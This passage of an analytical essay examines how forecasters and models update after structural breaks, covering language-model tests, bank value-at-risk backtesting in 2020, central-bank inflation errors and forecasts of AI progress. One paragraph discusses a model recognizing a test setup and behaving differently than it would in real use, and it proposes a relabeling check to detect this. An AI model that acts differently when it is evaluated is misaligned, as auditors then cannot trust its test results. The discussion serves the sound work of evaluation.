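*Learning to Adapt* (Qin, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) shows in theory how some networks can learn from drifting data to give recent observations more weight. Linlu Qiu and colleagues have trained language models to imitate a Bayesian, a method called "Bayesian teaching". If an audited model has had such training, the auditor should test it on kinds of series that the training did not include.

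### From artificial breaks to real ones

A model can do well on artificial series and badly on real ones if the artificial ones lack something important. Sprangers and colleagues trained forecasting models on synthetic data that contained no daily cycles, and the models failed on real hourly series. Adding daily cycles to the synthetic data cut the errors by 43% to 63%. Artificial breaks can mislead an auditor in the same way, because real breaks often happen gradually, change several things at once and come with news that a series of numbers leaves out.

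One compromise is to add artificial breaks to real series. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) describes an evaluation that makes controlled changes to existing benchmark series and compares each changed series with its original. This keeps the real noise and cycles, but the auditor can't calculate the exact ideal response because nobody knows the process that generated the original. The auditor can still measure how much the model's predictions change and how quickly. It makes sense to use fully artificial series to test how well the model updates, and altered real series to check whether it behaves similarly on realistic data.

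Some evidence suggests that people's behavior carries over from experiments to other settings. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* cites patterns like system neglect in studies of demand forecasting and pricing. There is less evidence for language models. Dudley and colleagues improved a pretrained model's forecasts of infectious disease and of market volatility around Federal Reserve announcements by giving it information about when changes would occur. This shows that a model can use information about real breaks, but not that it can find them unaided.

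A model might also adapt faster in the experiment than in use because it recognizes the setup, having learned that tidy series of random numbers usually contain a break. Exposure to earlier breaks can have a similar effect even when the model doesn't recognize a test. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the average back and forth several times, Llama adapted faster at each later switch. Dudley and colleagues point out that their models could learn from training alone that the break always came between the 10th and 20th observations. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), however, Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, responded weakly and inconsistently to a reversal, although its training data included a similar task.

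The auditor can check whether the model recognizes a test by giving it the same numbers with different descriptions, for example once as a test series and once as sales figures from a small shop. If the model adjusts to the break much faster in one case, the description must be the cause. The difference could be rational, since sales figures may break less often than test series, but the auditor then can't use the speed of adjustment in the test to predict the speed in use.

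A model's prior about real breaks may rightly differ from the rate in the experiment. Suppose a model has a reasonable prior that 1% of series break, and the auditor uses a rate of 5% without disclosing it. For a shift from 0 to 1 at a known date, the model will need about three more observations than the benchmark to reach even odds of a break, and the auditor should not count this delay against it. If the model sees many series in one session, it should learn the auditor's rate. If its prior is worth 100 series, its estimate should rise to 3% after 100 series and 4.2% after 400.

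The auditor can instead disclose nothing and use the experiment to measure the model's prior. In the earlier example of a shift from 0 to 1 at an unknown date, a Bayesian that assumed a break rate of 0.1% needed twelve typical observations to favor a break. A model that also needs twelve is acting as if breaks come once in a thousand periods, or once in 250 years for quarterly data, provided it gives each observation its proper weight. The auditor can check the weighting by regressing the model's changes in log-odds on the evidence, then compare the implied break rate with how often similar series have actually broken.

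## Bank risk models, inflation forecasts and forecasts of AI progress

An auditor who creates a structural break knows its timing and size. Bank supervisors in 2020, central banks after 2021 and people forecasting AI progress since 2025 had to judge one-sided errors without knowing either.

### Value-at-risk models in 2020

A bank's value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that its trading portfolio should exceed only with a small, stated probability. Supervisors use a one-day VaR at the 99% level, so if the VaR is correct, losses should exceed it on about 1% of days, or two or three days a year. They call a day when losses exceed the VaR an exception.

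The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced the standard test in its *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996). The test counts exceptions over 250 trading days. Up to four exceptions put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone and ten or more in the red zone. Under the committee's *Internal models approach*, the multiplier that turns modelled risk into required capital rises by a third, from 1.50 in the green zone to 2.00 in the red zone. The rules in force in 2020 used the same zones, with a multiplier that rose from 3 to 4.

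The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probability of each number of exceptions, assuming days are independent. Adding the probabilities within a zone gives the probability of landing in that zone.

| Share of days the limit really covers | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
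| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate still gets a green result 44% of the time. The committee uses three zones because no single cut-off would clear most correct models and also catch most bad ones. In the amber zone, the supervisor is supposed to ask the bank for more information before acting.

A red result is almost conclusive only if the chance of an exception stays the same all year. When markets fell in March 2020, volatility jumped, and many banks had several exceptions within weeks. A model that had been correct in February could reach the red zone by April, and its bank would have needed more capital during the crisis.

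In March, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the extra capital against what they held for risks that their VaR models left out. In April, the European Central Bank (ECB) temporarily lowered another part of the multiplier. In June, the European Union changed its law so that supervisors could disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021, bank by bank, if they did not result from deficiencies in the model. US rules already let a supervisor set a different multiplier for an individual bank. Unlike the British offset and the ECB's cut, the EU's exclusion required supervisors to decide whether a bank's model was at fault. The law specified no statistical test for this, so supervisors had to rely on their own judgement of each bank's explanation.

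### Separating the shock from the slow model

A calculation shows what such a test could look for. Suppose daily results are normally distributed, and their standard deviation triples for 40 days after 210 calm days. A slow model estimates the variance from the last 250 days, weighted equally. A fast model moves its variance estimate 6% of the way toward each day's squared result.

| Expected exceptions | Slow model | Fast model |
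|---|---|---|
| 210 calm days | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| First 10 turbulent days | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Next 30 turbulent days | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Whole year | 8.8 | 5.0 |

Even the fast model has more exceptions than expected in the first ten days, and a supervisor can reasonably attribute those to the shock. Over the next 30 days, the slow model has 3.6 more exceptions than the fast one because of its long window. The fast model's drawback is that its limit fails on about 1.3% of days in calm markets, instead of 1%. An auditor can make the same comparison by running both kinds of model on a bank's actual portfolio.

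A bank may use a long window because regulation requires it. The Basel Committee now requires banks to test each trading desk with a VaR based on the latest 12 months, equally weighted, and forbids rescaling past returns in a way that shortens this period. A bank that follows this rule will therefore learn slowly. Supervisors may have good reasons for wanting steady capital requirements, but then they should expect a cluster of exceptions after every jump in volatility.

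The EU's relief also covered a longer period than learning can explain. By the spring of 2021, a 250-day window contained no data from before March 2020, so an exception in late 2021 needs another explanation, such as a new shock or a fault in the model. Exceptions at rival banks on the same days are only weak evidence that a bank's model was sound. They show that the market moved sharply, but the rivals may have used the same kind of window.

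Two other checks depend much less on when the break came. In the first, banks must count exceptions separately for their actual results and for the hypothetical result of holding the previous evening's positions unchanged. If only the actual losses exceed the limit, the cause is probably trading during the day, which the model isn't designed to predict. The second check, the profit-and-loss attribution test, feeds each day's real market moves into the risk model and compares the resulting profit or loss with the hypothetical one. A desk passes if the two series have a rank correlation above 0.80 and similar distributions. Because the test supplies the actual market moves, a model can't fail merely for not predicting them. A failure points to missing risk factors or crude pricing, although a break can expose an omission that had not mattered before. The committee had published this test by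 2020, but in March of that year it postponed the rules containing it to January 2023, so the test was not in force when supervisors granted the relief.

The US guidance in force in late 2026 is the joint guidance issued that April and quoted in the opening section. It replaced the 2011 guidance and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It does not apply to generative or agentic AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another US bank regulator, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, says the guidance sets no enforceable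 standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). A bank that ignores a persistent bias in a credit model therefore faces no penalty under the guidance itself, whereas ten exceptions in a VaR model raise its capital requirement or can lead to the loss of its permission to use the model.

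### Inflation forecasts from 2021 to 2023

The Bank of England's one-year-ahead inflation forecast from November 2021 was 7.4 percentage points too low. The ECB made similar errors, and its successive projections for 2023 show how it adjusted. In December 2021, its staff projected that inflation would average 1.8% in 2023, but it averaged 5.4%.

| Projection for 2023 made in | Projected inflation | Error (points) |
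|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 1.8% | 3.6 |
| March 2022 | 2.1% | 3.3 |
| June 2022 | 3.5% | 1.9 |
| September 2022 | 5.5% | −0.1 |
| December 2022 | 6.3% | −0.9 |

The projections stopped being too low within nine months, and the next one was too high. A forecaster that refused to learn would not produce this record. Russia invaded Ukraine during this period and energy prices kept rising, so each projection also had to account for new information, and four upward revisions in a row do not necessarily mean that each one was too small.

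Independent evidence suggests that the inflation process itself changed. *The awakening of inflation and the return of the Phillips curve* (2026) finds that the response of euro-area inflation to slack in the economy varies sharply between episodes, and so rejects a stable relationship. In its model, a jump in costs makes firms change their prices more often, so inflation reacts faster than in calmer years.

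Sweden's parliament commissioned Morten Ravn and Carolyn Wilkins to evaluate the monetary policy of the country's central bank, the Riksbank, over 2015–2024, and *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* summarizes their findings. Through 2021 and 2022, the Riksbank kept forecasting a steady return to 2% even as inflation climbed. Its main model, MAJA, assumes that firms change prices at a fixed frequency and that a given fall in the currency always raises prices by the same amount. Research published in 2024 put that pass-through at 17.4% when inflation is high and 6.9% when it is low, so a 10% fall in the krona would raise prices by about 1.7% and 0.7% respectively.

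The Riksbank could hardly have estimated the higher pass-through figure in 2021, after decades of low inflation. Its errors that year therefore seem to come mostly from applying a defensible model to a new regime. Once the research was available, keeping a single pass-through figure became harder to defend. Ravn and Wilkins recommended that the Riksbank adapt its tools to a world in which large shocks and breaks may be more common, including by using scenarios more.

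The bias continued on a smaller scale. The Riksbank's *Account of Monetary Policy 2025* shows that its inflation forecasts for 2025, made in 2023 and 2024, were consistently too low, especially at longer horizons. *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* attributes this to models with constant parameters in a changing economy. That explanation fits the surge better than 2025, because the Riksbank's published forecasts, which include staff judgement, had more long-horizon bias than the constant-parameter models behind them. Judgement added to the error here, even though it improved the forecasts on average across all variables. The Riksbank decided that it should give the models more weight at long horizons. This is reasonable, but the evidence comes from little more than one episode, since many of these forecasts are for the same outcome, inflation in 2025.

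### A bias that depends on the level of inflation

The best evidence of a fault comes from calmer times. Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita (2025), in *The Bias of the ECB Inflation Projections*, tested whether the ECB's errors depended on how high inflation was when it made the forecast. Their regression, set out in a 2024 working-paper version, is

error = μ + θ × 1[S ≥ γ] + u

S is the inflation rate the staff could see at the time, and 1[S ≥ γ] equals 1 when S is at or above the threshold γ. The average error is μ when S is below the threshold and μ + θ otherwise. Granziera and colleagues estimated γ from the data separately for each horizon. They got 1.8% for every horizon beyond the current quarter, which matches other researchers' estimates of the ECB's true target before 2021.

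Granziera and colleagues found that the ECB's inflation forecasts were unbiased on average but too low when inflation was above 1.8%. That bias grew from 0.10 points one quarter ahead to 0.37 points four quarters ahead. Below 1.8%, the forecasts were slightly too high. The ECB expected inflation to return to target faster than it did, whether it started above or below. The post-pandemic surge did not cause this result, because Granziera and colleagues dropped the largest errors, including any above 1.5 points at horizons of three to five quarters.

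Granziera and colleagues then tested two possible excuses for the bias. The first is that the ECB takes the future paths of oil prices, interest rates and the exchange rate as given, so wrong assumptions about them could have biased its inflation forecasts. Oil price errors did help explain the inflation errors, but the bias remained after controlling for them. The second is that any model available at the time would have forecast a quick return to normal inflation. The researchers built several simple models on the same real-time data, and those that relied mainly on past inflation had the opposite bias, forecasting that high inflation would last longer than it did. A rule that always forecast 1.8% came closer to the ECB's pattern, although its bias was largest for the current quarter and the ECB's was largest a year ahead.

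The ECB's forecasts reverted to target faster than the simple models' forecasts, which is strong evidence against the idea that the ECB was simply following the data. Neither set of forecasts got the speed right. The findings hold with the threshold fixed at 1.7% or 1.75%, but they lose statistical significance at 1.85% or 1.9%. The regression also uses the whole record, so it doesn't show that the staff could have corrected the bias at the time.

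The bias may also be deliberate, rather than a sign that staff misread the evidence. Granziera and colleagues point out that a central bank may want its forecast to steer expectations back to target, and that in theory this incentive is strongest at intermediate horizons, where the bias is largest. If the bias is deliberate, anyone who uses the published figure as a plain prediction should adjust it. A central bank can settle the question internally by recording its models' forecasts alongside the published ones, as the Riksbank does. If the bias appears only after staff add their judgement, changing the model won't remove it.

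The large errors in forecasting the level of inflation in 2021–23 look mainly like the result of learning and bad luck. The repeated forecast of a quick return to target looks more like a fault, at least at the ECB, which was already making it before the break. Farmer and colleagues showed for interest rates that this kind of belief takes longest to correct from data alone, but by 2021 the ECB had more than twenty years of its own forecasts to examine.

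### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026

The possible structural break in AI progress is a change in its speed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human if the model succeeds at tasks of that length 50% of the time. METR's first estimates, published in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. METR noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but had only six data points for this. *METR time horizons* describes a later update that put the doubling time since 2024 at about 3.5 months.

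Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially. METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, so the new time horizons are not strictly comparable with those of 2025.

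In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found most of them too low. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting world events, missed by the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table shows some of the forecasts Todd scored.

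| Forecast | Forecast value | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, score on the mathematics test FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, score on the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters, combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, year in which AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | 2026 |

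Todd's explanation of these errors fits the two-process learner almost exactly. According to Todd, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last or revert to the old one, so the forecasts often fell halfway between the two. Over the 20 months from March 2025, the horizon grows by a factor of 7 if it doubles every seven months and by a factor of 52 if it doubles every 3.5 months. The midpoint, measured in doublings, is a factor of about 19. A forecaster who gave the two trends equal weight would therefore be too low if the faster one continued and too high if it stopped.

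To estimate how long rational learning could excuse a forecaster for keeping the slower trend, suppose one leading model came out each month and each deviated from the trend independently by about half a doubling. On typical evidence, a learner who started with even odds in March 2025 would have given the faster trend a 77% probability after four months and 98% after six. A learner who started at 1% would have reached 98% after eight. METR tests every model on the same tasks, so the deviations are not independent and the evidence was weaker than this calculation assumes. Still, by the end of 2025 a forecaster had good reason to abandon the slower trend. Todd reports having done so by then and being more accurate afterwards.

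### Panels asked more than once

A panel surveyed at known dates leaves a record of when its forecasts changed, which is stronger evidence than one person's account of when they changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5.

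Both forecasts imply a doubling time of about seven months, the rate before 2024. A doubling time of 3.5 months would have implied about eight hours by December. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model, which was already close to the December forecasts.

The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours during 2030 means one doubling every two and a half to three years, a sudden slowdown to about a quarter of the speed they expected for 2026. The median superforecaster said 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown. Medians from separate questions may not describe any one person's view, so an auditor would want to check individual answers before calling this a defect. The institute could have run this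 check on the day the survey closed, because it doesn't require outcomes.

A forecaster can rationally expect AI progress to slow, for example because of limits on computing power or money. The forecasts would then be too low as long as no slowdown came, as in the peso problem. The forecaster can defend them by having stated the probability of a slowdown in advance and lowered it as months passed without one.

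The panel did revise upward on a broader question, how much AI will affect society by 2040. Panelists answered in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, using a ten-level scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Nobody can say yet whether these revisions were large enough, because the outcome won't be known until 2040 and nobody has measured how strongly the evidence from those nine months bears on it.

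The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier study in which experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress, on three other benchmarks. Errors in the same direction in separate rounds of forecasting are harder to excuse than a single error, because the forecasters could have learned from the first.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored another survey, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the result of 40.7%. That forecast was higher than the one Todd made in August 2025 for the end of 2026, so a much better forecast was possible with the information available. The survey's accuracy on FrontierMath may have been partly luck, since the same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about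 13 points too low on a test of computer use.

### A large revision on evidence few people can see

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, revised its views faster than the panel did. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff. By 10 November, all the group's forecasters expected one in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

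The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

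The right size for the revision depends on how reliable METR's estimate is. If METR was five times as likely to report this figure when the speed-up was real as when it wasn't, a probability of 4% should rise to 17%. For the probability to reach 50%, METR would have to be 24 times as likely to report it. Readers outside METR and Anthropic can't work out which ratio is closer to the truth, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues also used other methods, such as extrapolating how much of Anthropic's research work AI has automated, and most of these pointed to 2027 as well. But several of them draw on data from the same company over the same months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

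One way to use METR's estimate is to keep only the simulated futures that match it, which gave a median date of February 2027. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later. So conditioning on a single surprising number can overstate the change, and a second data point partly corrects this.

### What the benchmarks leave out

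Most of the forecasts and outcomes that Todd scored concern benchmarks, and how far benchmarks reflect useful work is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons at 80% success with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as the real-task horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. METR's newer tests show a similar gap. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

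A forecaster who expected slow progress in research judgement may have been more accurate than one who expected slow progress on FrontierMath, even if both used the same reasoning. Todd notes that most forecasters, Todd included, were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now. The benchmark forecasts show that people underestimated the speed of progress on tasks with checkable answers, but provide much less evidence about everything else.

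These records also can't show how well most individuals handled the evidence, because they are mostly medians and the panels' members did not publish the probabilities they gave to the faster trend each month. Todd made five formal forecasts with ranges, and two outcomes fell outside, both on the high side. If these were 80% ranges and the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of the five 26% of the time. The questions were not independent, because a single acceleration moved most of them together, so adding more benchmarks from the same 18 months won't help much. It would help more if the panels gave the probability of a doubling time below five months over a fixed future period and updated it every month, so that an auditor could compare each revision with the models released since the last one.
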